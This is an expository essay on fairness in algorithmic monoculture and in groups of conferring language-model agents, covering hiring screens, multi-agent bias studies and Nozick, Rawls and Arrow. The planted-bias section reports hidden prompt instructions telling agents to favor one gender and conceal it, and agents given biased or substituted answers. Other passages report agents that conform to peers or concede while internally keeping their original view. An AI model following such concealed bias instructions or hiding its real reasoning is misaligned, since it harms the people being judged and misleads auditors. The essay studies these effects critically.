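How much this matters depends on the value of being considered. In an unpublished manuscript that Hedden and Raghavan discuss, Creel argues that only people whose application reaches a human have had a chance at the job. People excluded by a shared system could reasonably reject it if a cheap alternative would reduce the exclusion rather than just move it to others. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a sports team that misses the playoffs still had a chance at the championship when the season began. They think passing a screen is usually worth little to someone who doesn't get the job. But a team can prepare for next season,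 whereas a pymetrics applicant couldn't try the games again for 330 days.

Hedden and Raghavan also reject the argument that monoculture is more likely to exclude a whole social group. Suppose 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates. Under polyculture, a group of ten can go without jobs even if not all 90 algorithms are biased against it, because algorithms that disagree can leave someone out without ranking them near the bottom. A candidate can be second on every list and get no job if each firm has a different favorite. Which system is riskier for a group depends on the algorithms. If every available algorithm puts some group last, one shared algorithm is certain to exclude a group. If none does, a shared algorithm can't exclude a whole group, but a mixture still could.

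Another worry about monoculture is that it leaves the same people jobless year after year, but Hedden and Raghavan show that polyculture can do this too. Suppose one firm ranks Ida first, Tom second and Eve third, and another ranks them in the opposite order. The firms hire Ida and Eve. If both rankings reverse the next year, the firms still hire Ida and Eve, and Tom is still without a job. If the firms had shared a ranking, reversing it would have got the person at the bottom hired.

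These examples show that monoculture need not be worse, but they don't show how real labor markets behave. The hiring study came out two months after the critique and doesn't discuss it, though some of its details point to possible replies. In Peng and Garg's model, the cut-off under a shared score falls until all the jobs are filled, but the study used a fixed cut-off of 0.5 for every position. Most people in the study applied to only one or two positions, whereas firms in Hedden and Raghavan's examples can choose from everyone. If firms pursue the same few candidates and each candidate accepts only one offer, some searches may fail. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge this possibility. They cite Baek, Bastani and Chen (2025), whose *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* finds that total welfare can improve greatly when firms respond strategically to a shared algorithm instead of following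 its recommendations.

The other reply is that two markets with the same unemployment rate can differ in how long each person stays unemployed. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that long unemployment harms people's health and lowers their chances of future interviews. Rankings that change often would spread the rejections around, as Hedden and Raghavan expect of any good algorithm, but game results that stay fixed for 330 days would keep them on the same people.

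The argument about fixed numbers also applies only where something is scarce. Hedden and Raghavan give film awards as a counterexample. Every jury can honor the same actor, so a shared ranking would exclude more people. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine and criminal justice for later work.

They take the objections about information more seriously. Independent algorithms together provide more information than one algorithm of the same quality, as in Peng and Garg's model. But a vendor could in principle combine many algorithms by averaging their scores. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, this combined algorithm selected slightly better candidates than independent algorithms did, and a single ordinary algorithm did worst. Building it might be impractical, since someone would have to collect every firm's separate judgment. The advantage of independence is also smaller in practice, because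 human evaluators share biases too, such as a preference for attractive candidates.

Perhaps the most compelling objection, according to Hedden and Raghavan, is that a shared algorithm may never discover its mistakes. If the first few people of a certain kind do badly by chance, an algorithm that always picks whoever looks best stops choosing people of that kind and learns nothing more about them. Several separate algorithms are less likely to all have the same bad luck. In simulations of repeated hiring from 100 candidates, independent firms learned more about who was good than firms sharing one ordinary algorithm. Pooling all the firms' initial information into one algorithm removed most of this disadvantage and led to better hires overall.

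### Randomizing the decision

Creel and Hellman propose adding some randomness to the algorithms so that the same arbitrary decision doesn't repeat everywhere. They don't ask for the algorithms to be less arbitrary. In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024), Jain, Creel and Wilson extend the idea to scarce goods in general. They rely on the philosopher John Broome, who holds that a person with a claim to something deserves a chance of getting it, even if others have stronger claims.

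Suppose the four employers with the shared model each give an interview to a random 20% of the people below the cut-off. To keep the number of interviews at 58, each also turns away about 14% of those above it. The share of applicants whom all four reject falls from 42% to 17%. With ten employers, it falls to 4.5%. The change also lowers the share of interviewees who are suitable, by an amount that depends on how good the model is. If 60% of the people above the cut-off and 30% of those below it are suitable, that share drops from 60% to about 56%.

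Each employer needs a separate draw. If the vendor drew once for each applicant and sent the result to every client, 42% of applicants would still fail everywhere, and the draw would change only which applicants they were. A vendor could easily make this mistake, because it may well prefer to give the same person the same answer each time. But separate draws bring back the problem with "or", since they can widen the gap between two people's chances of getting at least one interview.

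Employers would lose less if they randomized only near the cut-off, where scores are least useful for telling who is better. This would also avoid treating two nearly identical people in opposite ways. But it wouldn't help someone like Kyle Behm if a shared error had put him far below the cut-off.

Hedden and Raghavan question whether fairness calls for a lottery at all. Job candidates differ in merit, and perhaps the job should go to the person with the strongest claim. They argue that even if Broome is right, giving everyone some chance isn't always an improvement. If the fair chances for two people were 90% and 10%, giving the job to the first outright would be closer to those chances than tossing a coin. This is a good argument against equal lotteries but a weaker one against the proposal above, in which people above the cut-off keep a much higher chance than those below it.

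Randomization also has a practical benefit that doesn't depend on Broome's argument. Bana advises employers to regularly let a random subset of applicants through the first stage and see how they do. This would help supply the measure of quality that the hiring study lacks and address Hedden and Raghavan's worry about undiscovered mistakes. A few applicants per position may be enough for this, but substantially reducing systemic rejection requires many more.

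Another approach is to give people more routes to a job. In *Algorithmic Pluralism*, Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2024) argue that the priority should be to ease severe bottlenecks, points many people have to pass through to reach an opportunity. Adding vendors is the most obvious way to do this, but it helps only if their models make different mistakes. Bommasani and colleagues warn that models from different companies can reject the same people, especially if the models share training data or an underlying model.

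## Groups of language-model agents that decide together

Language-model agents that confer read each other's answers and the reasons for them. Two screening models may make the same mistakes, but they don't read each other's output. An agent tested alone doesn't see other agents' answers and reasons, so the test may not show how it will answer in a group.

A discussion usually works like this:

1. Each agent receives the same description of a person and answers a question, such as whether the person is a high credit risk.
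2. Each agent reads the others' answers and reasons, then answers again.
3. The rounds continue until the agents agree or reach a limit. If they still disagree, a fixed rule settles the matter, such as taking the last agent's answer.

In a chain, by contrast, only the first agent answers independently. Each later agent reads what came before, and the last answer counts.

### How discussion changes a gap

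Suppose three agents each judge 80% of men and 80% of women correctly. If their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is right for 89.6% of each group. But if all three agents misjudge the same women, perhaps because the models learned from similar data, voting corrects none of those mistakes and accuracy for women stays at 80%. If mistakes about men are still independent, the vote is 9.6 percentage points more accurate for men than for women, even though each agent is equally accurate for both.

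Discussion can produce the same gap even when the mistakes are independent. In 38.4% of cases, exactly one of the three agents is wrong. A vote overrules that agent, but in a discussion its reasons may persuade the other two. If this happens in a quarter of such cases for women and in none for men, accuracy for women drops back to 80%.

Combining answers can also shrink a gap. If three agents make errors independently and each is right about 80% of people, except that one is right about only 60% of women, a majority vote is right about 83.2% of women and 89.6% of men. The group's gap is 6.4 points, compared with 20 points for that one agent, unless the others defer to it.

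*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that every frontier model it tested changed some answers to match those of other participants. The effect was strong when the others' answer was close to the model's own and negligible when it was far from it. Ten participants often had no more influence than five. Conformity may therefore matter most for borderline applicants, for whom a yes and a no are almost equally plausible.

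Whether deferring to the majority helps depends on whether the majority is right. In the groups studied in *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026), one agent switching to a better majority answer could be enough to turn a loss from discussion into a gain, and one switch to a worse answer could do the opposite. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) reports that a group can recover from a wrong majority if agents voice their disagreement, but may reach a wrong consensus if they withhold it.

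The final transcript may not show whether agents agreed or only gave in to the majority. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined agents' activations, the numbers a model computes as it produces an answer, and found that agents that had given in still represented a premise of their original answer. Three matching answers may therefore reflect one opinion and two concessions, so an auditor should keep the answers from before the discussion. Small design choices also affect how often agents give in. Hiding an agent's earlier answer from it raised the rate from 8% to 89% in one small model.

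The order of speaking matters because later agents treat the reasons given by earlier agents as evidence. Li, Gao and Wang (2026), in *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm*, gave chains of four identical agents 70 scenarios, each with three people of different ages, genders and races. Every agent divided 100% among the three people. The researchers measured inequality in the division using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all three get the same share. Between the first agent and the fourth, the coefficient rose for seven of the eight models, including from 0.077 to 0.109 for GPT-4o and from 0.133 to 0.186 for DeepSeek-V3. It fell for Gemini 1.5 Pro, from 0.149 to 0.119.

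In one scenario about work visas, a single agent split its preference 40/30/30 among three applicants. The researchers then added the statement that young people often accomplish innovative things. The first agent in the chain gave the youngest applicant 60%, the second raised this to 70%, and the last two kept it at 70%.

A higher Gini coefficient doesn't necessarily mean unfairness, though, because it measures how strongly an agent prefers one person, whatever the reason. In a scenario about a scarce kidney, the patients were 50, 80 and 90 years old, and a doctor might also prefer the youngest. The prompts told agents to take age, race and gender into account, which a real lender or employer probably wouldn't do.

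### Twenty teams judging income and credit

Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) tested discussion on tasks closer to real decisions in *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*. They used ten models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Mistral, first alone and then in teams of three different models. Twelve teams predicted whether each of 488 people in US census data earned more than $50,000 a year, and eight predicted whether each of 763 customers of a German bank was a high credit risk.

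The researchers tested two discussion formats. In Memory, agents refined their answers step by step while seeing all the other agents' output. In Collective Refinement, each agent first wrote a draft independently and then revised it after reading the other drafts. Discussion ended when all three agents agreed. If they still disagreed after five rounds, the last agent's answer was used. Nearly every discussion ended in agreement.

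The main measure was the difference in a system's accuracy between men and women. Discussion led to different results in three teams on the income task.

| Team | Members' accuracy gaps when alone | Team's gap, Memory | Team's gap, Collective Refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Nemo | 0.109, 0.108, 0.115 | 0.133 | 0.136 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-4.1 | 0.095, 0.108, 0.109 | 0.092 | 0.077 |
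| GPT-4.1, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.109, 0.158, 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.099 |

The first team had a larger gap than any of its members, and the second had a smaller one. In the third, discussion brought the gap well below Grok 4's. Madigan and colleagues conclude that nobody can predict a team's bias from its members' biases and that each team needs its own test.

The result also depends on the fairness measure. Equal opportunity compares the true-positive rate between groups, which here is the share of actual high earners whom the system identifies. The first team's members had gaps of 0.131, 0.069 and 0.151. In the Memory format the team's gap was 0.003, which almost satisfies equal opportunity, even though the same discussion widened the accuracy gap. In the other format the team's gap was 0.147.

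To compare all the teams, Madigan and colleagues calculated the proportional change from each member's gap to its team's:

(team's gap − member's gap) / member's gap.

The table shows the median change and the 99th percentile, which is close to the largest increase. Precision is the share of positive predictions that are correct, and the false-positive rate is the share of actual negatives that the system labels positive.

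| Gap between men and women in | Income, median | Income, 99th percentile | Credit, median | Credit, 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −3% | +129% | −8% | +131% |
| True-positive rate | −80% | +127% | −80% | +135% |
| False-positive rate | −12% | +656% | −16% | +666% |
| Precision | +6% | +921% | +10% | +414% |

Madigan and colleagues describe a pattern of small, frequent reductions in unfairness and rare but severe increases. This pattern fits the accuracy gap, but the true-positive gap typically fell by a large amount, so most teams were much fairer than most of their members by the standard of equal opportunity.

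The extreme increases are less alarming than they look. A gap can't shrink by more than 100%, but it can grow by any amount, and a tiny starting gap makes even a modest increase a large percentage. Suppose three agents have gaps of 0.02, 0.15 and 0.28, and their team's gap is the average, 0.15. That is a 650% increase for the first agent, even though discussion has left the average gap unchanged.

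In the study's largest increases, the team's gap was larger than one member's but smaller than another's. Grok 4 alone had a precision gap of 0.023, and one of its teams had a gap of 0.256, about eleven times as large. But Claude Sonnet 4, another member of that team, had a gap of 0.277 alone. The largest increases in the accuracy gap were relative to GPT-4o Mini, whose gap of 0.052 was unusually small. Its team's gaps of 0.121 and 0.117 were still below the 0.142 of another member, GPT-4.1 Nano.

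### How much could be chance

The first team's gap did exceed all its members' gaps, but only by 0.018 to 0.028. If a model is right about 80% of people, and half of the 488 are women, the standard error of its accuracy gap is

√(0.8 × 0.2/244 + 0.8 × 0.2/244) ≈ 0.036.

A measured gap of 0.11 is therefore compatible with a true gap from about 0.04 to 0.18. An uneven split between men and women would widen this range.

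Comparing a team with its own member is more precise, because both judge the same people and only those whose result changes affect the comparison. If discussion changes whether the answer is right for 10% of people, the standard error of the change in the gap is about 0.03. At 5% it is about 0.02. A change of 0.02 could come from five women's results, so the first team's increase and the second team's reduction could both be due to chance. The drop from Grok 4's gap of 0.158 to its team's 0.080 is harder to explain by chance. The true-positive figures are less certain than the accuracy figures, because they depend only on the people who really were high earners.

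Picking out the most extreme results makes chance variation look like a real effect. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) describe a related mistake of their own. They had compared the spread of a model's scores across six demographic groups with the difference between two runs of the same test. The spread was about 2.4 times as large, which they took for substantial disparity. But six random draws from a normal distribution span 2.53 standard deviations on average and two draws span 1.13, so noise alone would produce a ratio of about 2.25.

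Their benchmark also included a condition in which one model played an advocate and a skeptical reviewer before deciding. They had predicted that adding this kind of structure would increase disparities, but they did not find an increase. However, one model playing both parts isn't a real discussion, since no agent reads another's answer.

Madigan and colleagues told the single models to give no reasons but asked agents in a team to explain themselves, so some of the difference between single models and teams may come from writing out reasons and not from discussion. A test in which single models also explained their answers would separate the two effects.

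The study also does not show fair components making an unfair system. The researchers measured each model's gap but did not certify any model as fair, and every member in the table already had a gap of 0.08 or more. Newer models have since replaced all ten, so the figures are weak evidence about what a lender would use today.

### Planting a bias and following it

Researchers can also study a group by giving it a known bias. Wu, Jiang and colleagues did this in *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems* (May 2026), using systems that predicted whether Portuguese secondary-school students would pass mathematics. In some runs, they added a hidden instruction to some agents' prompts, telling those agents to favor female students in borderline cases and not to mention it. In other runs, the instruction was to favor male students.

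They compared three systems:

- One agent makes the prediction.
- An explanation agent summarizes patterns in the data, and a prediction agent uses the summary.
- A conventional statistical model also makes a prediction. If it and the prediction agent agree on pass or fail, the system uses the statistical model's figure. If they disagree, a judge agent decides.

The measure adds the fall in the favored group's predicted failure rate to the rise in the other group's. If the instruction lowers the rate for women from 30% to 20% and raises it for men from 30% to 35%, the shift is 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. The baseline for each comparison is the same system without the instruction, so the measure leaves out any existing gap.

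The table shows the shift toward female students when every agent in the system had the instruction. The last column is the sum of the shifts in the third system when only one agent at a time had the instruction.

| Model | One agent | Two agents | Three agents and statistical model | Sum of single-agent shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.088 | 0.132 | 0.103 | 0.070 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.090 | 0.184 |
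| Gemini 3 | 0.387 | 0.497 | 0.366 | 0.188 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.290 | 0.161 | 0.083 | 0.128 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 0.296 | 0.226 | 0.143 | 0.194 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that agents together amplify bias by more than the sum of their separate effects. In the third system, that holds for only two of the five models. The difference is large for Gemini 3 (0.366 against 0.188) but within the margin of error for GPT-5.4.

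The third system's design explains how this can happen. If only the prediction agent is biased, its altered predictions often conflict with the statistical model, and an unbiased judge can reject them. If only the judge is biased, few cases reach it. When both are biased, the prediction agent creates more disagreements and the judge settles them in the same direction. In a second dataset, on Portuguese-language classes, Gemini 3's joint effect was 0.140 and the sum of the separate effects was 0.113, a difference well within the margin of error.

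Adding agents did not generally increase bias. The average shift was 0.246 with one biased agent, 0.225 with two and 0.157 in the third system with all three biased. When only the prediction agent was biased, adding the statistical model and the judge cut the average shift from 0.205 to 0.054. An independent component that doesn't read the prompts therefore seems to reduce bias, but less so when the judge is also biased.

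The planted bias had more effect when it matched a pattern already in the data. Female students passed mathematics more often, and instructions favoring them shifted a single agent's predictions by 0.246 on average, compared with 0.095 for instructions favoring male students. In the language classes, where male students passed more often, the average shift was 0.06 for instructions favoring female students and 0.16 for those favoring male students. The mathematics test covered only about 79 students, so the exact sizes are uncertain.

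Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues controlled the bias more tightly in *Corrupting Ties* (November 2026). They replaced an agent's answer with a prewritten one, rather than instructing the agent to be biased, and counted how many later decisions changed. Their Qwen and Gemma agents predicted income, reoffending and hospital readmission, each for a sample of 1,000 people. Decisions changed most in chains and rings, and least in groups where agents could read many others' answers. In a star-shaped network, replacing the central agent's answer had more effect than replacing an outer one's.

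This is likely because an agent in a chain may see only the planted answer, while an agent in a well-connected group sees it beside several ordinary ones. Li and colleagues found that fully connected networks often amplified bias the most. Their result may still fit this explanation because they measured how strongly agents preferred one person, and agents that share all their reasons can grow more confident without changing their choice.

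Chataigner and colleagues also found that many decisions could change while group measures changed only slightly. Changes in opposite directions cancel out, as with the résumés submitted under two names. Some models moved away from the planted bias, so an auditor can't assume that agents will copy what they read.

### Neutral alone, biased together

In the experiments above, the bias was either already present in the members or planted by the researchers. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) reports a collective bias among agents that showed none when tested alone. Groups of 24 identical agents played a naming game. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked the letter Q or M. Both gained 100 points if they matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent was shown its last five interactions but wasn't told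 it belonged to a group.

Every group eventually settled on one letter. Agents with no preference would also do this, but each letter would win about half the time. M won all 40 runs with Llama 3 and all 40 with Llama 3.1. Before their first interaction, agents based on Llama 3 had chosen M only 48.7% of the time. M also won 36 of 40 runs with Llama 2. It won 26 of 40 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is within the range expected by chance.

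Ashery and colleagues traced the bias in Llama 3.1 step by step:

1. With no history, an agent chose M 50.8% of the time, which is not significantly different from half.
2. After a match, it almost always kept the same letter. After a mismatch, it almost always switched. Across all histories, its choices were still balanced.
3. After two mismatches, the balance broke. An agent that had played M and then Q chose M next 84.8% of the time. An agent with the mirror-image history chose Q only 45.1% of the time.
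4. Across the likely histories, agents now chose M 56.3% of the time. More of them therefore met partners who played M, which produced more matches on M, until the whole group used it.

Each agent thus had the bias from the start, but showed it only in response to histories that interaction creates. A test could detect the bias in a single agent by giving it each history and its mirror image, but not by starting from an empty history. For a hiring panel, the equivalent test would show an agent the same discussion twice, with the candidates' genders swapped the second time, and compare its answers.

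Agents in this game choose between letters rather than social groups, and they earn points for agreeing on any option. In a variant with the names Alice and Bob, Llama 3 groups chose Alice in all 40 runs, but the names served only as labels. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) comes closer to the social case with a task designed to reveal gender bias. Agents in its experiments received an adjustable push toward one option. In every model family tested, nearly the whole group aligned when the push was strong enough and the agents' answers had little randomness.

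*Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) ran naming games with models from seven families and found that in mixed groups, the stronger model's choice took over. Upgrading one member of a team of three could therefore change the team's decisions more than its single vote would suggest, although the result comes from a game with no correct answer.

A few agents that never change their answer can also move a group. Once Ashery and colleagues' Llama 3 agents had settled on the less favored letter, one such agent among 48 was enough to switch the group to the favored one. Switching a group away from the favored letter took six. With Llama 2, the same switches took 11 and 16 agents out of 24, respectively. An agent that never changes its answer might also keep a group on a fair answer, and researchers have begun to test this by pairing one fairness-aligned agent with another.

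## Whether one fair system can make many systems fair

A developer can train one system to act fairly but usually doesn't control the other systems whose decisions combine with its own. In the 1970s, political philosophers debated a similar question, whether fair dealings between individuals produce a fair overall result. Robert Nozick thought they did if everyone started from a just position, while John Rawls thought they often didn't.

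### Just steps and fair background conditions

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick argued that if people start with what they are entitled to and every later exchange is just, the result is also just, however unequal it is. A just exchange is roughly a voluntary one without fraud. In his best-known example, a society has divided its money in whatever way the reader considers fair. A million basketball fans then each pay 25 cents to watch Wilt Chamberlain, who gains $250,000. The original division is gone, but nobody has been wronged, so Nozick sees no reason to restore it.

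Rawls (1978), in *The Basic Structure as Subject*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same kind of change: many separate agreements, each fair on its own, can together erode the conditions that made them free and fair. As an extreme example, suppose 1,024 people with $100 each pair off and toss fair coins for everything they have, and the winners pair off again. After ten rounds, one person has $102,400 and the other 1,023 have nothing. Every toss was voluntary and gave both players the same chance. But a person with nothing has to accept almost any job on any terms, so their next agreement is much less free.

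Rawls therefore treated society's main institutions, which he called the basic structure, as the first subject of justice. Taxes, inheritance law and public education should keep correcting the background conditions. Within those institutions, people can pursue their own aims under simple rules, such as keeping their contracts.

The theorems about composition show that fair steps may fail to preserve a pattern, such as similar chances for similar people, but they don't settle this dispute. Nozick made a related point with the Chamberlain example, but he took it as an argument against requiring patterns. He could say that nobody has a right to see a job advertisement, so a shop that outbids an employer for a visitor's attention wrongs no one. Anyone who thinks that equally suited people should be about equally likely to hear of a job needs an answer closer to Rawls's.

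On Nozick's view, a developer's task is mostly finished once a system doesn't deceive, coerce or break agreements. But his theory also requires a just starting point, or compensation for past wrongs, and a hiring model that learns from decades of discrimination doesn't start from a just point. Even Nozick sometimes judges a combined result separately from the steps that led to it. He held that nobody may take the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever they like, or get around this limit by acquiring several water holes one at a time.

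On Rawls's view, fair conduct by each system is necessary but not enough, and somebody has to watch over the whole. He didn't give this job to individuals because rules for ordinary transactions can't be too complicated or depend on information that people don't have. An AI agent can follow more complicated rules than most people can, but it may also lack the information.

Critics of Rawls object that the choices people make within the rules also determine who gets what, so justice can't be a matter of institutions alone. This objection is stronger for a widely used AI system than for a person. One person who bargains hard affects few people, but if one model conducts millions of negotiations, the way it bargains affects people much as a market rule would.

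### One advertiser repairs its own result

Ruth and Dan's case shows how much information a single participant needs. They are equally suited to the job, and the employer bids on each with probability 0.8, but the shop wins the ad slot 60% of the time for Ruth and only 10% of the time for Dan. As a result, Ruth sees the job advertisement 32% of the time and Dan sees it 72% of the time.

Dwork and Ilvento give a method by which the losing bidder can correct this alone:

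1. For each person w, find q_w, the chance that the rival leaves them available. This is 0.4 for Ruth and 0.9 for Dan.
2. Find the smallest of these chances, q_min, which here is 0.4.
3. When a person is available, run the usual classifier with probability q_min/q_w, and otherwise do nothing.

A person's overall chance is then q_w × (q_min/q_w) × p_w, or q_min × p_w. Differences in the rival's preferences between people no longer affect this chance, and the gap between any two people is smaller than the original fair classifier allowed. For Ruth, the ratio is 1, so the employer still bids with probability 0.8. For Dan, the ratio is 0.4/0.9, so the probability falls to about 0.36. Each now sees the advertisement 32% of the time.

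The table compares this repair with RandomizeThenClassify, in which the platform draws one task at random before running its classifier. The platform here uses a fair coin, and Ruth and Dan each visit 1,000 times.

| | Job ad reaches Ruth and Dan | Job ads shown | Household ads shown | Job ad reaches them if the shop stops bidding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.32 and 0.72 | 1,040 | 700 | 0.80 and 0.80 |
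| Employer changes its bids | 0.32 and 0.32 | 640 | 700 | 0.80 and 0.36 |
| Platform draws the task first | 0.40 and 0.40 | 800 | 350 | 0.40 and 0.40 |

The employer's repair loses it 400 showings and doesn't help Ruth. The employer could do slightly better by always bidding on Ruth and bidding on Dan with probability 0.44, which would give each a 40% chance. It can't raise Ruth's chance further without outbidding the shop, which leaves her available only 40% of the time.

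With more visitors, the method can make the employer reach people much less often. If the shop claims one visitor 98% of the time, q_min is 0.02, and an employer that followed the method exactly would reach everyone else in Ruth and Dan's position only 1.6% of the time. If the shop always claims a particular visitor, q_min is 0 and the method doesn't work. The employer could relax the rule for people who are very different from the hardest person to reach, but it would need the similarity metric to know who they are.

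The repair also depends on the shop's behavior staying the same. If the shop stops bidding and the employer doesn't notice, the employer creates a gap of 44 percentage points between two equally suited people. Dwork and Ilvento note that competitors may not agree to share information about their behavior, and that sharing it could compromise privacy. They add that an auditor who examined the repaired classifier alone could raise a false alarm, because it bids on Ruth with probability 0.8 and on Dan with probability 0.36.

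### Copying a rule that is already fair

A participant can more easily make the whole system fair if the rest of the system already treats people fairly. Dwork and Ilvento consider a city where private schools assign their students to science or humanities programs, and a public school district assigns everyone else. If the private schools' rule is fair to their own students, the district can make the whole city fair by copying it.

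Suppose private schools give a student with a certain talent for science a 70% chance of a science place. If the district gave all its students a 50% chance, its rule would be fair in isolation, but equally talented students in the two sectors would have chances 20 percentage points apart. A rule shared by both sectors would help here, because each student goes through it only once and the comparison is between students in different schools. When many employers share one hiring model, however, the same people can be left without an interview anywhere.

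Copying works only if the district has enough places of each kind. Dwork and Ilvento also describe two school districts, only one of which can afford instruments and teachers for an orchestra. If students can't transfer, the poorer district can't make the region fair by choosing its musicians more carefully, because it has no orchestra.

### Participant, last decision-maker or platform

A fair system can do more from some positions than from others. An ordinary participant, like the employer, controls only its own decisions. It can offset another participant's preference if it knows that preference, but mostly by giving less to the people others favor.

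The last decision-maker can overrule earlier decisions only for people who reach it. The résumé screen passed 90% of the able people in one group and 60% in another. A later stage could equalize the groups by turning away a third of the able people who arrive from the first group. This is the same calculation as the employer's, with 0.9 and 0.6 as the chances of being available. If everyone reaches the last stage, as when a hospital's chief physician reviews every patient's treatment plan, the final decision-maker can also help people whom earlier decisions disadvantaged.

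A platform that sets the rules has the most control and needs the least information. It can draw the task first without predicting how any advertiser will bid. Robust cohort selection similarly requires the selector to know only the limits on later rules. But a platform may lose revenue by adopting a fair rule, so it needs a reason to adopt one, such as a legal duty. A platform is also part of a larger system. Two advertising platforms could each show a job ad fairly to their own visitors, while people who use both see it far more often than equally suited people who use only one.

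### A fair agent and a biased partner

The experiments in which researchers planted a bias in a conferring agent show how one unfair agent can affect a group. *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (Chaki, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) tested whether one fair agent can instead improve another's decisions. Two language-model agents had to divide a hospital's scarce resources among eight patients. In the standard version, the hospital had three intensive-care beds, two ventilators, three surgical slots, 80 hours of nursing and limited supplies of two drugs. The patients differed in age, gender, race, income, citizenship, medical needs and chance of survival.

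Over three rounds, each agent proposed a division, gave its reasons and responded to the other's proposal. Before each round, one agent received five passages from a philosophical text that set out one of six ethical frameworks. Its partner was either neutral, with no ethical instructions, or biased, with instructions to favor patients who were white, male, young, rich and citizens over those with greater medical need. With 50 sets of patients, six frameworks and two kinds of partner, there were 600 debates. The agents ran on Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, both released in 2024.

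The main measure was the share of a patient's needs that a division met. A patient who needs a bed, a ventilator, a drug and nursing but gets only the drug and nursing scores 0.5. The table shows the average score of the worst-off patient in each agent's final proposal.

| Framework given to the fair agent | Fair agent, with neutral partner | Neutral partner | Fair agent, with biased partner | Biased partner |
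|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian (largest total benefit) | 0.504 | 0.418 | 0.462 | 0.233 |
| Egalitarian (least inequality) | 0.673 | 0.573 | 0.615 | 0.283 |
| Rawlsian (best result for the worst-off) | 0.668 | 0.371 | 0.593 | 0.061 |
| Prioritarian (extra weight for the worse-off) | 0.743 | 0.658 | 0.711 | 0.503 |
| Care ethics (dependency and vulnerability) | 0.703 | 0.525 | 0.615 | 0.185 |

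The sixth framework was libertarian and used Nozick's book, but the published averages leave it out.

The fair agent's proposals were better for the worst-off patient than its partner's in every row. They were slightly worse, by 0.03 to 0.09, when the partner was biased, so the agents probably influenced each other. The biased partner had the same instructions throughout, but its final score ranged from 0.061 to 0.503 depending on the fair agent's framework. This suggests that the fair agent's arguments mattered, though the averages don't show how far the biased agent moved from its starting position. Its lowest score came from debates with the Rawlsian agent, whose framework was most directly concerned with the worst-off.

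Chaki and colleagues conclude that two agents can jointly reach a fair result that neither would have reached alone. Their averages don't establish this, because they describe each agent's final proposal separately, and the proposals remained far apart. In the Rawlsian debates, the fair agent's plan would meet 59% of the worst-off patient's needs on average, while the biased agent's plan would meet 6%. A hospital's rule for choosing between them could therefore matter more than anything the fair agent achieved by persuasion.

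One debate that the paper reports in full led to a worse allocation. A utilitarian agent was paired with a neutral one, and the hospital had only 45 units of the first drug. The utilitarian agent's opening plan stayed within that limit and gave the worst-off patient a score of 0.50. By the end, the two agents' plans used 50 and 53 units, and the worst-off patient's score had fallen to 0.25. That patient was probably a 90-year-old with pneumonia, from whom both agents had withdrawn the drug while giving more of it to others. Chaki and colleagues present this as a negative example and recommend enforcing the resource limits, which a few lines of ordinary code could have done by rejecting both plans.

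The measure also has a weakness in that it counts a need as met if the patient gets any amount of the resource, so one unit of a drug counts as much as a full course. An agent can therefore raise its score by spreading drugs and nursing thinly. This may help explain why the prioritarian agent outscored the utilitarian agent on the utilitarian measure and the Rawlsian agent on the Rawlsian one. Chaki and colleagues suggest instead that the models lean toward prioritarian views.

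The experiment also applies Rawls's principle to a case he had set aside. In a note to his 1978 essay, Rawls wrote that he had proposed maximizing the position of the worst-off only as one principle among several for the basic structure of society, not as a general basis for morality. In another note, he left special health care as a problem for later. The Rawlsian agent's results are therefore little evidence for or against Rawls's theory, which would more naturally apply to how a country funds its hospitals than to which patient gets a bed.

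### What Arrow's theorem has to do with it

Chaki and colleagues attribute the agents' failure to reach a fully fair outcome to economist Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem about combining several people's rankings into one. Suppose three doctors rank three patients for a single bed. The first ranks them Ana, Bo, Cy; the second Bo, Cy, Ana; and the third Cy, Ana, Bo. Two of the three doctors prefer Ana to Bo, two prefer Bo to Cy, and two prefer Cy to Ana, so majority voting can't rank the patients.

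Arrow proved that the problem isn't specific to majority voting. With three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while meeting three conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

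Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out a debate that guarantees a fair outcome. It applies to rules that combine fixed rankings, whereas each agent in the hospital study submits one division of resources and can change its mind after hearing the other's reasons. The theorem also doesn't imply that two agents will disagree. If they come to share a ranking, the group can adopt it.

Arrow's conditions also concern whoever ranks the options, which here means the agents rather than the patients. If both agents prefer a racist division, the first condition requires the group to prefer it too. A hospital that always adopted the fair agent's plan would violate the third condition, but its patients would be better off. Arrow's framework leaves out how much each option benefits each person. The measures in the hospital study depend on that information, and a rule that adds up benefits or compares the worst-off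 patients isn't subject to the theorem.

A simpler explanation is that standards of fairness conflict. Suppose a hospital has six hours of nursing to divide between two patients. An hour improves the first patient's condition by 0.1 or the second's by 0.05. To get the largest total benefit, the hospital gives all six hours to the first patient, for a total of 0.6. To do the best for the worse-off patient, it gives two hours to the first and four to the second, so each gains 0.2. No discussion can satisfy both standards, but once the hospital has chosen one, it can calculate how to divide the hours.

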